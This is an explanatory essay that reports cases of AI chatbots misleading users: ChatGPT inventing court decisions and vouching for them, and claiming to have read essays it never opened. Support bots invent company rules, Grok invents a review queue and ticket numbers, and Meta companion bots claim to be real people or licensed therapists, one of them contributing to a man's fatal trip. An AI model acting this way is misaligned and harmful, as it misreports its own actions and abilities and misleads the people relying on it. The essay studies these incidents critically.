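Steven Schwartz, who did the legal work, had about thirty years' experience but practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He had never used ChatGPT and assumed it was "like a super search engine". He first told it to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the time limit. ChatGPT described the law in general terms and agreed with the argument, but cited no cases. Schwartz then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, and in Castel's words, "the chatbot complied by making them up".

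Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the resulting brief and filed it on 1 March 2023 without reading any of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of them. The court could not find several either, and in April Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca filed a set of excerpts that Schwartz had put together. The lawyers later acknowledged that ChatGPT had generated six of the decisions:

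- *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*
- *Shaboon v. Egyptair*
- *Petersen v. Iran Air*
- *Martinez v. Delta Airlines*
- *Estate of Durden v. KLM Royal Dutch Airlines*
- *Miller v. United Airlines*

*Varghese* looked convincing at a glance because it named three real federal judges and had a docket number and a citation, 925 F.3d 1339. The citation refers to page 1339 in volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series, but that page is part of *J.D. v. Azar*, a real decision by a different court. The docket number also belonged to another case, and the clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* confirmed that the opinion was not authentic.

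The text was much less convincing, and anyone who read the excerpts with some care would have noticed that something was wrong. *Varghese* began as Susan Varghese's suit over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then became Anish Varghese's complaint that an airline had refused to board him on an overbooked flight from Bangkok. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". *Petersen* cited itself as a precedent, and *Miller* applied a treaty on international flights to a crash between Denver and Colorado Springs.

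*Varghese* also cited other decisions, some invented and some real but about other subjects. One was *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, which the lawyers told the court they could not locate. The Supreme Court decided a case by that name in 1996, but it has a different citation and does not discuss the bankruptcy question. Someone who searched only for the name would have found the real case and might not have checked further.

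In the sanctions proceedings, the lawyers representing Schwartz and his firm accidentally listed three of the invented cases as authorities in the first version of their brief, though they quickly corrected it.

### "Is Varghese a real case"

Schwartz gave the court screenshots in which he asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" and "Are the other cases you provided fake". ChatGPT replied that *Varghese* "does indeed exist". It also said that the cases it had provided were real and that he could find them in the *Federal Reporter* and on the paid legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis.

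Nothing in Castel's order suggests that ChatGPT had searched either database. The conversation contained ChatGPT's earlier description of *Varghese*, with the judges' names and a citation. ChatGPT may have confirmed the case partly because that was consistent with its description.

Schwartz gave the court two accounts of when he had questioned ChatGPT about the cases. In an affidavit of 25 May, he wrote that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content". This strongly suggested that he had checked before at least one of the filings. In a declaration of 6 June, he wrote that he had asked only after 4 May, when Castel ordered LoDuca to show why the court should not penalise him. By then Schwartz "highly suspected" that *Varghese* was not real, and ChatGPT's answer confirmed his suspicion that it was replying without regard for the truth. He gave no date for the questions. Castel treated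 his changing explanations as evidence of bad faith.

If the first account is right, ChatGPT's assurance may have helped get the invented cases into court. If the second is right, the assurance was still false but did little harm, because Schwartz already doubted it and had submitted the cases. People who cite Mata as a case where a lawyer checked with ChatGPT and believed the answer are relying on the account Schwartz later abandoned.

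Schwartz also had better evidence than any answer from ChatGPT, because he had searched for the full text of *Varghese* and failed to find it. He testified that he thought such a case might be unpublished or difficult to access, but a *Federal Reporter* citation refers to a published decision. Published federal decisions are easy to find, so failing to find one is strong evidence that it doesn't exist, unlike failing to find one of o3's private chats. Schwartz had confirmed two of ChatGPT's other cases through his firm's research service, which may have made the missing ones easier to excuse.

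Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered the lawyers to write to Mata and to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented decision. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. He mainly objected that the lawyers had kept standing by the cases after others questioned them. He wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's reply.

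### From one case to more than 2,000

Willison suspected in 2023 that the story would spread widely enough to keep many lawyers from making the same mistake. In *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), he called this assumption naive and linked to a database of similar cases.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, maintains the database. It contained about 712 cases at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reported that the database listed 2,184 cases worldwide, including 1,492 in the United States, when Charlotin updated it on 10 October 2026, so the total tripled in less than ten months.

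Charlotin includes decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually a fake citation but sometimes another kind of AI-generated argument. He leaves out cases where one side only accused the other, with some exceptions he calls judgment calls. He does not try to track every fake citation or use of AI in court, and a filing that nobody questioned will not appear.

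Many of the database's 2,184 entries do not record a court punishing a lawyer. In Vaquill's count of the American entries, 885 involve people representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyer entries record a professional sanction. Others record a warning or an order to explain what happened.

The database is also a poor source of information about ChatGPT in particular. The column for the AI tool reads "Implied" or "Unidentified" in 466 of the 587 lawyer entries. About 57 entries mention ChatGPT or one of OpenAI's GPT models, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. No column records whether the person asked the chatbot to confirm its citations, as Schwartz did, so nobody can use the database to work out how often people ask or what answer they get.

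The total can only go up unless Charlotin removes entries, but the trend in new cases is less clear. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* gives 574 American cases for the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025. But Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports a legal scholar's finding that cases worldwide fell in the second and third quarters of 2026. Both can be true, since the year could have started very high and then declined. A decline might mean that people are checking more carefully, or that judges have stopped writing about every fake citation they see.

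Legal Reader describes LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors, in which 53% were citations to cases that do not exist, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. *Varghese* contained all three kinds of error. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, explains that a free lookup tool can show whether a cited case exists, but somebody has to read the case to find out whether it supports the point it is cited for.

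Judges have made these mistakes too. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi federal judge's order that cited a nonexistent decision and attributed declarations to fictitious people. The judge acknowledged that a law clerk had used an AI tool, and in October 2026 an appeals court removed him from the case. An Oklahoma state judge told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research and that an order he drafted cited two nonexistent cases.

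In Mata's case, Avianca's lawyers discovered the invented decisions because they had a good reason to look them up. Most people who show a document to a chatbot have no opponent checking the chatbot's answer.

### The essays ChatGPT praised

The writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose several of her essays to link to in a query letter, which authors send to literary agents to seek representation. *Diabolus Ex Machina* (Guinzburg, 2025) reproduces the conversation in screenshots she described as unedited and compares the experience to an episode of *Black Mirror*.

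She gave ChatGPT links to her essays, and it responded with praise and quotations, as if it had read them. She began to wonder whether it had. According to a blogger who reposted part of her piece, the clues included quotations of lines she had not written and links that did not work. When she challenged it, ChatGPT first maintained that it was reading the essays, later admitted that it was not, and then went back to inventing their contents.

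The invented quotations are the best evidence that ChatGPT had not read the essays, because a quotation can be checked against the text. Praise for an essay's honesty or voice could apply to thousands of essays, and a writer may be slow to question it. Guinzburg was well placed to notice the invented lines because she had written the essays herself. If she had asked about someone else's essays, she would have had to open each one and search for the quotation.

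ChatGPT also could not have read an essay through a broken link. It might have remembered something about a published essay from its training, but this would not explain the sentences she never wrote.

Her screenshots don't include a log, so readers cannot tell whether ChatGPT tried and failed to open the links or never tried. Unless she edited the images, ChatGPT invented the quotations in either case.

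ChatGPT admitted to fabricating and then did it again, whereas o3 never gave up the central claim of its story about the lost prime. When a colleague admits to not having read a report, we usually expect them to read it before discussing it again. But if the text of an essay was missing from the conversation before ChatGPT apologised, it was still missing afterwards. Pasting in the essay would have fixed this, but asking ChatGPT to be honest and try again did not.

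A user can test whether a chatbot has opened the links it was given by adding a made-up one and asking for comments on all of them. If it praises the essay at the made-up address, its comments on the others deserve no trust. A chatbot that passes could still be unreliable, since it might report the broken link correctly but invent a quotation from a page it did open.

In January 2026, a related story circulated online about a reporter who received a fake transcript from a chatbot. Web searches do not find the original article, so the reporter, the model and the supposed conversation are unidentified. It is unclear whether the reporter asked if the transcript was genuine. The story therefore adds no evidence to the other two cases, but a fake transcript is dangerous because it attributes words to a particular person, and a reporter without the recording might publish them.

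### How a blocked page becomes a summary

In 2024, Nilay Patel, an editor at the technology site The Verge, tested ChatGPT by giving it the address of one of his own articles and asking for a summary. According to Willison's *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article*, the model, GPT-4o, invented the entire summary. The Verge blocks ChatGPT from opening its pages, so the model had not read the article.

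The most likely sequence is as follows:

1. Patel pastes in the address. It becomes part of the conversation, and the addresses of news articles often contain words from the headline.
2. Before opening the page, ChatGPT's browsing tool consults The Verge's robots.txt, a public file in which a website tells automated programs which pages they may request.
3. The file contains the line "User-agent: ChatGPT-User", which names the program that opens pages for ChatGPT, followed by "Disallow: /", which covers every page on the site. The tool obeys, so the article's text never reaches the model.
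4. The model writes a reply using what it does have, which is the address, the request for a summary and its training on a great many other articles.
5. Patel sees a fluent summary that looks the same as one based on the article.

Willison found the block in The Verge's file, but he does not show ChatGPT's log, so the middle of this sequence is an inference. The tool may have sent the model an error message, which would make this a clearer case of deception, or the model may never have called the tool. In either case, the conversation did not contain the article.

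The block explains why the text was missing but not why the model wrote a summary anyway. At the fourth step, the model could have told Patel that it couldn't open the page, as Willison thinks it should have.

Patel noticed the problem because he knew his own article. Willison describes the episode as a new twist on ChatGPT's old problem of guessing what a web page contained from its address. Once ChatGPT could open some links but not others, whether a summary was based on the page itself could depend on a file that most readers of The Verge have never heard of.

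An honest interface would show users what happened separately from the model's account of it. The software that runs the browsing tool can tell whether a page loaded. It could display a short notice above the reply, saying that ChatGPT did not open the page because the site blocks it and inviting the user to paste in the text. Since the model would not write this notice, it could not leave it out, and the user would see any contradiction between the notice and the reply.

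For Guinzburg, the same interface could have marked each link as opened or not opened. It could also have checked every passage ChatGPT put in quotation marks against the retrieved text. A simple exact-match search would catch any quoted line that appears nowhere in the essay. The interface should also show how much text it retrieved, because a page behind a paywall may supply only its first few paragraphs.

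None of this would guarantee a good summary, since a model can open a page and still misread it or answer mostly from its training. But readers who know whether the page opened can tell whether the summary is worth comparing with it or can be ignored.

Schwartz's question is harder to handle because he gave ChatGPT no page to open. To answer honestly, ChatGPT would have had to say that it had not looked up *Varghese*, could not do so in that conversation, and might have made the case up. It could then have suggested that he look for page 1339 of the cited volume.

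### Did these users misuse ChatGPT?

One objection is that these users asked ChatGPT to do something it could not do. A chatbot that has invented a case is unreliable for checking whether the case exists. On this view, Schwartz's question was never a real check, and a professional should have known that.

The objection is strong in his case. He had a duty to verify what he wrote for the court, he knew of free websites where he could look up a citation, and he did not disclose that he had failed to find *Varghese*. His initial confusion is easier to forgive because ChatGPT was only a few months old then, but he did not need to understand language models to be suspicious of a published decision he could not find.

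Still, his carelessness doesn't make ChatGPT's answer acceptable. He asked directly whether a case was real, and ChatGPT told him that it was and where to find it. Castel's order settles what the lawyers owed the court. OpenAI was not a party, and Castel did not have to decide whether a company should sell a product that answers such questions this way.

The objection is much weaker for Guinzburg. She was using the chatbot in an ordinary way when she asked for its opinion on some essays, and it was reasonable to give it links because the product can open many web pages. She also noticed the errors and asked about them, as careful users should. If ChatGPT could not open the essays, the simplest way to prevent the misuse was to tell her so, but it carried on as if the links had worked.

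Many of the people in Charlotin's database fall between the two. Most were representing themselves, and Hicks notes that they often turn to AI because they cannot get a lawyer. They have less training than Schwartz and less reason to know that a chatbot can invent a case, including its judges and docket number. Telling them to verify everything is sound advice, but some will try to verify the chatbot's answers by asking the chatbot.

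## Support bots and Grok invent company rules and review queues

Air Canada, the software company Anysphere and Elon Musk's xAI each ran a bot that misinformed someone about the company's own business. A company is normally the best authority on its own rules, so customers seem to have little reason to check elsewhere when its bot gives them a false one.

### A refund after the flight

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to a screenshot of part of the reply, customers who "have already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". Moffatt bought a full-price ticket that day and, a few days later,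 another for the journey home.

The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page on the site with a different rule. Under that rule, customers could not ask for the discount after they had finished travelling.

Moffatt applied on 17 November and then exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent the screenshot, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The employee also pointed out the link and wrote that Air Canada had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still did not pay the difference, and the dispute went to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia.

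The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the main record of what happened. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". That phrase is Rivers's account of what the argument implied, and the decision does not quote Air Canada as using it.

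Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, which roughly means carelessly giving someone false or misleading information that causes them a loss. Moffatt had to show five things:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It made the statement negligently.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
- Relying on it caused a loss.

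The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because he was its customer. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare.

The link to the correct policy was a reasonable point in Air Canada's favour, since Moffatt could have opened it. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. This seems right, because people open a link for more information when they still have a question, and the chatbot had apparently already answered Moffatt's question.

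Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, a total of C$812.02. He based the damages on a bereavement fare of C$380 each way, which an Air Canada employee had given Moffatt by phone. The airline offered no evidence to contradict that figure. The damages appear to be C$20 too low because of two addition errors. The original tickets cost C$1,640.36 together, not C$1,630.36, and the discounted flight to Toronto would have cost C$464.23, not C$474.23.

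### What the ruling can support

This case is not evidence about how language models behave, because the chatbot may have been a much simpler program displaying a reply that an employee had worded badly or forgotten to update. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and Rivers described chatbots only in general terms, as automated systems that respond to a user's input. Moffatt used this one less than three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Journalists still often include the case in lists of AI hallucinations. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), for example, describes a "fabricated" policy and then discusses models that fill gaps in their knowledge.

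The Air Canada ruling is still a useful precedent on liability, because Rivers's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. He held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. A customer misled by a language model could make the same argument.

It is less certain how far a court would follow this ruling. A small-claims tribunal in one Canadian province does not bind courts elsewhere, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. The airline relied on its tariff, the contract containing its terms, but did not supply the relevant part. Rivers rejected this defence as unproven, so a company that produced a clear contract term might do better.

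PYMNTS concludes that courts, regulators and insurers now agree that a company is responsible for what its model says, but Moffatt's case is the only ruling it cites. It also reports that Lloyd's of London launched insurance in May 2025 for businesses facing claims over AI products that underperform, and that FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, warned its members about hallucinations. These steps show that insurers and regulators take the risk seriously, but not how a court would decide the next case. Businesses have good reason to buy insurance even when they don't know how a court would rule.

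### Cursor's one-device rule

In April 2025, some users of Cursor, Anysphere's AI coding assistant, found that switching between devices logged them out. One of them contacted customer support and received an email from "Sam", which was a bot. According to eWeek, the bot said Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature", but Anysphere had no such rule.

The answer was persuasive because a one-device rule would cause the logouts the user had noticed, and trying again on a second computer would have seemed to confirm it. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that the email described the rule as a new policy, which would also explain why customers had not heard of it. A customer could not easily tell a strict rule from a software bug.

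The user posted about the exchange on Reddit and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Other customers complained, and some reported cancelling their subscriptions. Goldman calls this "a wave of cancellations", while the AI Incident Database's *Cursor AI support bot ("Sam")* says only that cancellations reportedly followed, and neither gives a number.

Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder, then replied on Reddit that the company had "no such policy" and that customers could use Cursor on several machines. He blamed "a front-line AI support bot", apologised and wrote that the company was investigating a bug that caused the logouts. eWeek links the logouts to a security update.

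The original Reddit post no longer exists, so Sam's exact words survive only in other people's reports. The rule was certainly a fabrication, because Truell confirmed that it didn't exist, even though admitting this embarrassed his company. He didn't say which model Sam ran on or what information it had about Cursor's real policies, so it is unknown whether Sam also deceived users in the sense of contradicting information it had.

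Some of the anger was about the bot's name, Sam. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, criticised Cursor for not telling customers that Sam was a bot. According to eWeek, Cursor now labels AI-generated support replies.

A label gives customers a reason to doubt an answer, but they may still need a person to find out the real policy, and a person can be hard to reach. In *Are the email addresses published by Cursor not manually processed?*, an undated thread on Cursor's forum, a customer complained of getting only AI replies from every published address. Someone advised asking explicitly for a human review and warned that it might take a few replies.

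A label might also affect who pays for a mistake. Moffatt won partly because it was reasonable to rely on the chatbot, and a company could argue that customers who know they are dealing with AI should check what it tells them. Rivers did not think customers should have to check one part of a website against another, but his decision doesn't mention any warning that the chatbot might be wrong. A court might treat a clearly labelled bot differently, in which case a label meant to protect customers could make it harder for them to recover their money.

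### Grokipedia's imaginary review desk

Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia, with articles written by its AI model, Grok. In one incident that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found on X, Grok misled a user about edits to Grokipedia "repeatedly and over months". Grok described internal review queues, channels for escalating problems to human teams and a process for publishing the user's edits. It also gave ticket numbers and promised results in 48 to 72 hours. None of this existed or was available to Grok, and Grok admitted this when the user confronted it.

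On 5 January 2026, the user, Ashley Luna, wrote "I got played" in an X post that Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reproduces. Luna added that Grok had admitted lying "the whole time" and that nothing submitted in the chats was connected to a review. Grokipedia was then about ten weeks old, so "months" can mean at most a little over two months.

The paper does not independently confirm the post, because Shaffer Shane and colleagues worked from posts on X and their entry probably rests on the same evidence Luna shared. Only xAI's logs could show every message and whether Grok ever tried to send an edit anywhere.

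Grokipedia had a real review queue, but Luna's chats were apparently not connected to it. The Next Web's *Elon Musk’s AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating* explains that readers could suggest corrections, which an AI would approve or reject. Columbia University's Tow Center, a journalism institute, found that the median suggestion in the first few months received a decision in about three minutes, according to an analysis in the law and security publication Lawfare.

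Grok's figure of 48 to 72 hours was therefore wrong by a factor of roughly a thousand, even as a description of the real queue. It sounds more like what a support desk with human staff would promise. Grok's mention of human teams was also misleading, since Grok itself was increasingly both suggesting and approving the edits, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

Luna's belief was still reasonable. If Grok writes an encyclopedia and reviews corrections to it, a user might well expect Grok to be able to pass on a correction from a chat. By contrast, someone who asked o3 about phone calls could reason that a chatbot has no phone.

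### How one false answer leads to the next

Suppose a user tells Grok that a Grokipedia article has the wrong opening date for a lighthouse and asks it to fix the mistake. Grok has no tool to do this in the chat, but it replies that it has submitted the correction for review. Grok then bases its next reply on a conversation that includes this false statement.

When the user asks how long the review will take, the question assumes that a review is under way. An honest reply would have to reject that assumption and contradict what Grok has just written, while "48 to 72 hours" answers the question and agrees with everything before it. Later inventions can keep the story consistent in the same way. If the user asks for a reference, Grok can give a ticket number. If the article hasn't changed after three days, a backlog is a plausible explanation because real reviews run late. If the backlog annoys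 the user, Grok can offer to escalate the ticket to a human team.

These are all sensible questions for a real support desk. Here, each one lets Grok add another detail that makes the review seem more official. The invented delay also makes the user less likely to doubt the earlier inventions, because it explains why nothing has happened.

A working ticket system would interrupt this process. If Grok had sent it a request, the system would have returned a real ticket number or an error message, which Grok could have used in its reply. Without a tool result, the conversation contains only Grok's claims and the user's questions about them.

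Starting a new chat may not help, because the user may repeat Grok's earlier claim. Asking why a ticket is late, for example, tells Grok that the ticket exists. It would be better to ask whether Grok can submit edits to Grokipedia from this chat, which doesn't assume the answer. Grok could still answer falsely, so the user should also look for the suggestion on Grokipedia itself.

The lighthouse example is made up, and Luna's conversations may have developed differently. But the example shows how a long, consistent false story can grow from one reply to the next without anyone planning it.

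### What Grok's admission proves

Luna wrote in the post that this "wasn't just a misunderstanding or a glitch" and that Grok was "clearly programmed like that". Shaffer Shane and colleagues list the case under strategic deception, which implies that the falsehoods served some goal.

Luna is right that behavior this persistent was not a single random error. But a model that tends to answer as if it had a support desk could do so every time a user asked, for weeks, without xAI having programmed it to invent one and without remembering a plan from one chat to the next. The paper's entry doesn't identify what goal the invented queue served.

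Grok's admission doesn't show that it planned to deceive the user either. Once a user accuses a chatbot of making up a review process, an apology for lying is a plausible next reply, just as a ticket number was earlier. Grok's statement that the chats had no connection to any review is more believable, because its earlier answers didn't match how the real queue worked.

A reasoning trace from before the confrontation would be more informative, especially if it showed Grok recognizing that it could not submit edits and then deciding to hide this. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that a trace does not always reflect what drives a model's answer, and they acknowledge that it is difficult to establish scheming conclusively in any individual incident.

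Grok's false statements would have wasted the same amount of Luna's time whether or not it intended to mislead anyone. Intent matters more to xAI, because training a model not to claim abilities it lacks might not stop one that was pursuing a hidden goal.

### Who paid and who could correct the error

| | Air Canada | Cursor | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost to the user** | The extra fare, plus 15 months between the refund request and the ruling | Time, confusion and, for some, a subscription they might have kept | Weeks of effort on edits that went nowhere |
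| **Cost to the company** | C$812.02 and the work of defending the claim | An unknown number of cancellations | No known payment |
| **Who corrected the statement** | An employee by email, then the tribunal | A co-founder, in public | Grok, when the user confronted it |

Moffatt, the Cursor customers and Luna had little power to correct these errors because the companies held the information needed to do so. Anysphere had the strongest reason to act quickly, because its customers were discussing the false rule in public and could leave at once. A short post from Truell was enough to correct it. Air Canada faced a private complaint from one customer, and the tribunal ordered it to pay a year after its employee had conceded that the chatbot was misleading.

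Moffatt's victory would probably not help Luna much, because negligent misrepresentation requires a loss, and it is hard to put a price on hours spent suggesting edits to a free encyclopedia. A Cursor customer who had bought a second subscription because of Sam's email would have a clearer claim.

Some people did get Grokipedia corrected. The journalist Charlie Savage found that its entry about him mentioned articles that did not exist and events that never happened. *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026) describes how Grok removed most of these errors after a reader proposed an experiment. Savage had a blog where he could publicise the errors and a reader willing to help, which many people in his position would not have.

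The real queue later stopped working. Lawfare found that decisions on suggested edits fell to essentially zero after about 24 April 2026, leaving 13,002 suggestions "in review" on the pages it examined. xAI made no announcement to users, according to *Grokipedia's Deafening Silence with Renée DiResta* (Klonick, DiResta and Patja, 2026). Someone who used the proper form that summer could have waited for months, as Luna did, even though the suggestion really was in a queue.

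## Companion chatbots claim to be human or licensed

Companion chatbots, which companies offer for friendship, romance or role-play, have misled people about being AI. One on Facebook told a confused man that it was a real woman and gave him an address. Others on Instagram claimed to be licensed psychologists.

### "I'm REAL"

Thongbue Wongbandue was a 76-year-old former chef in Piscataway, New Jersey. He had had a stroke in 2017, had recently got lost in his neighbourhood and was waiting for a dementia screening. In March 2025, he packed a bag to visit a friend in New York, though his wife knew of no one he could be visiting there.

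The friend was "Big sis Billie", a chatbot on Facebook Messenger. Horwitz (2025) reported the story for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using transcripts from the family. Meta, Facebook's owner, had created the original Billie in 2023 with the model and reality TV star Kendall Jenner. It deleted that character within a year but kept a version with a different picture and the same opening line, "I'm Billie, your older sister and confidante."

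The whole conversation runs to about a thousand words:

1. Bue types the letter "T", apparently by accident, and the bot starts chatting. His daughter Julie describes every message after that as "incredibly flirty".
2. Bue addresses Billie as his sister and invites her to visit. The bot asks whether he means a "sisterly sleepover" or something more.
3. In often garbled messages, he explains that he has had a stroke and is confused, but that he likes her. When he writes that he won't die before meeting her, the bot confesses to feelings "beyond just sisterly love".
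4. He suggests that they meet first. The bot offers to come to New Jersey that weekend.
5. He proposes visiting Billie instead. The bot replies that it is only 20 minutes away and could leave the apartment door unlocked.
6. He asks repeatedly whether Billie is real. "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" the bot answers.
7. He asks where Billie lives. The bot gives him 123 Main Street, Apartment 404, in New York, with a door code, and asks whether to expect a kiss.

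On 25 March, Bue's wife hid his phone, his daughter tried to talk him out of the trip, and his son called the police, who said they could not stop him from leaving. He set off that evening. He was hurrying through the dark to catch a train when he fell near a university parking lot and injured his head and neck. He died on 28 March, after three days on life support.

The OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025) classes the case as an AI incident because the bot's behaviour "directly led" to the man's death. "Directly" is too strong, since a man in his condition could have fallen on any walk, but without the invitation he would have had no reason to rush to the station that night. Julie thinks he would probably have stayed at home if the bot had not told him it was real. Nobody can test that, but he asked the bot more than once whether it was real, which suggests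 that the answer mattered to him.

Four months after Bue's death, a Reuters reporter chatted with Billie and other Meta characters, which often suggested meeting in person and assured the reporter that they were real. Billie proposed a date at a real rooftop bar in Manhattan. The bot's reply to Bue was therefore also not a one-off caused by garbled messages.

### The label and the rulebook

A disclaimer at the top of Bue's chat read "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate," but Billie's first few messages pushed it out of view. The letters "AI" stayed under Billie's name in small type, but the profile picture had a blue check mark next to it, which Meta uses to mark a profile as authentic. A user who noticed both could reasonably have been unsure whether Billie was human, and when Bue asked, the bot gave him the wrong answer.

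Horwitz also saw "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of more than 200 pages that Meta's staff and contractors used when building and training its chatbots. Under these rules, a chatbot could tell someone that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer by poking the stomach with healing quartz crystals. The stated reason was that "there is no policy requirement for information to be accurate". The rules also did not restrict bots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users.

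Meta could defend not requiring its chatbots to be accurate about everything, because no company can guarantee that a language model will be right about medicine. But Meta always knows that Billie is not a person, so it could have forbidden the chatbot from claiming to be one without having to check any facts.

The document also permitted romantic conversations with children, and Meta's reply focused on that. Meta spokesman Andy Stone confirmed that the document was authentic, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said the company had removed them. Meta had not changed the provisions that allowed false information or romantic role-play with adults. It declined to comment on Bue's death or to explain why it let chatbots claim to be real people, but told Reuters that Billie "is not Kendall Jenner and does not purport to be Kendall Jenner".

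### Licence number LP94372

In April 2025, the technology site 404 Media reported on therapist characters in Meta's AI Studio, a tool for making chatbots that people can talk to on Instagram. The article, *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists*, opens with a conversation in which the reporter tells a bot "I'm severely depressed" and asks whether it is a licensed therapist. The bot says yes and, when asked for its credentials, lists a doctorate, a board certification, more than 10 years' experience and the licence number LP94372. It then offers to guide the reporter through checking the number with the licensing authorities.

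The credentials were invented. The reporter had similar conversations for weeks with bots made by other people and some made by the reporter, and most of the therapy bots gave credentials when pressed. The questions were leading only in that they asked about licences, as a cautious patient would ask a new therapist.

The offer to verify the number resembles ChatGPT's assurance that Schwartz could find *Varghese* on Westlaw. It sounds like something only an honest professional would suggest, so it reassures users who don't check. Checking may not be enough, either. The San Francisco Standard's *Fake credentials, stolen licenses* (2025) reports that bots from at least two companies gave licence numbers belonging to real therapists. A patient who looked one up would find a valid licence and would have to notice that it was in somebody else's name.

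### Where the falsehood comes from

These false claims usually begin with a character that somebody wrote. Meta wrote Billie, which falsely claimed in its opening line to be the user's older sister. Users created most of the Instagram characters and did not have to write much. When an eWeek writer typed only "Therapist" into AI Studio, the tool created "Mindful Maven" and a picture of a smiling middle-aged woman.

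A one-word character description doesn't include a licence number. The model supplies such details because it tends to stay in role, and a psychologist would have a licence number, just as a woman inviting someone to her apartment would have an address. "123 Main Street" is typical of sample forms, so the model probably made it up. OpenAI's o3 claimed to have made phone calls when apparently nobody had asked it to play a person, so a written character isn't necessary for such claims, but it makes them much easier to produce.

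Both of these would have mattered less if the bots had been required to step out of character when someone sincerely asked. Meta could have kept Billie, and even the flirting, while requiring a truthful answer to "are you real?" It later added something similar for therapists without deleting the characters. By June 2025, according to 404 Media, its chatbots answered questions about being a "licensed therapist" with a script explaining that they were not licensed. But the script also appeared in unrelated chats when someone used that phrase, and a rule that depends on one phrase may miss a user who asks "are you qualified?"

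It can be hard to tell whether a question is sincere. Someone writing a detective story with a chatbot might ask a suspect "are you really a doctor?" and want the suspect to lie. But staying in character with someone who sincerely wants to know is the worse mistake, because that person may act on the false answer, as Bue did when he set out for the station. Breaking character unnecessarily only interrupts a scene, and the user can ask to carry on. Bue had also given clear signs that he was sincere, since he mentioned his stroke and his confusion and then asked the same question several times.

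### The role-play defence

An actor who plays a surgeon does not deceive the audience, because nobody believes he can operate. Likewise, if a user knows that the chatbot Billie is fictional, "I'm real" is a line of dialogue and creates no false belief. Many people knowingly choose this entertainment, and constant interruptions would ruin it for them.

Character.AI, a platform with millions of user-made characters, told the Associated Press that its characters' words "should be treated as fiction", according to PhillyVoice's *An AI chatbot posed as a licensed mental health provider* (2026). Mondaq's *Pennsylvania Sues Character.ai Over Chatbot That Posed As Licensed Psychiatrist* sets out the related legal argument that a user who has been told a conversation is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it.

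The argument is sound, but whether it applies depends on what the user knows when the bot makes the claim. Bue evidently did not know that Billie was a chatbot. According to Horwitz, he never expressed a wish for romantic role-play, and he packed a bag to visit her. Meta did not make this argument to Reuters, but someone defending the company could reply that it cannot design its products around its most confused customers, and that most people would have noticed the letters "AI". That has some force as a defence of the label, but it does little to excuse the bot's answer, because a user who asks whether Billie is real has just indicated that the label did not settle the matter.

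In the Instagram case, the 404 Media reporter knew that the therapists were chatbots and had created some of them, so those conversations deceived nobody. They show what the bots would tell a patient who asked, but not how many patients believed it.

In June 2025, the Consumer Federation of America and other groups complained about Character.AI's and Meta's "therapy" chatbots to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law. Thubron reports in *Character.AI and Meta "therapy" chatbots spark FTC complaint* that one Meta therapy bot had 2 million interactions, and that users had exchanged 46 million messages with a Character.AI bot whose description read "I'm a licensed CBT [cognitive behavioural therapy] therapist". Some of those users were surely playing, and the counts don't distinguish them from people who wanted treatment.

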